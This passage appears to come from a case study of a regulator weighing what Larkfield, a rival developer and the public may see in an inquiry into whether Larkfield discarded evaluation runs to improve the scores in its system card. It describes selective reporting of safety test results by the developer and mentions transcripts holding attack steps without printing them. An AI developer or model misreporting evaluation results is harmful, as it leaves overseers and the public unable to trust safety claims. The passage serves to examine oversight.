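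The developers' claim therefore holds for a small but important part of the file, but not for most of the evidence that would prove concealment. In Larkfield's transcripts, four pages in five contain neither dangerous material nor genuine trade secrets. Publishing everything would still be reckless, and pages with dangerous material outnumber those with genuine trade secrets by five to one. If an overseer has to choose between a blanket claim of secrecy and no disclosure rule at all, it has asked the developer for too little detail.

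### What Larkfield, Marrowby and the public see

| Item | Larkfield | Marrowby | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of all 15 runs | Now | When the public does | When the case ends, in the corrected system card |
| Transcripts | In full | No | A summary without attack steps |
| Cloud provider's logs | Its own jobs; its outside lawyers and expert may read the rest | No | The number of runs |
| Messages about the discarded runs | Those that the draft findings rely on | No | Short quotations in the findings, without junior staff's names |
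| Marrowby's letter | Yes, without Marrowby's own secrets | Its own copy | That a competitor raised the point about repeated runs |
| Names of the contractor and the engineer | No | No | No |
| Staff memos | No | No | No |

Larkfield can read Marrowby's letter because the office may use the letter's point about repeated runs against Larkfield. Larkfield doesn't get the contractor's screenshots, since its own logs now prove the scores. If the state sues, a judge could change some of these decisions, and staff have told both sources this.

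The office gives Marrowby no information before the public gets it. It refuses Marrowby's records request and tells the company that a six-month halt is not an option. It also sends Marrowby and eight other developers the questions about discarded runs, with ten days to answer.

The foundation doesn't need 3,000 pages to decide whether to pay its $2 million. Larkfield lets an expert chosen by the foundation read the transcripts at Larkfield's offices if the expert promises not to copy the attack steps or discuss them with other developers. The expert may tell the foundation how many runs Larkfield discarded and whether the transcripts support its reasons for discarding them, and Larkfield can't edit what the expert says.
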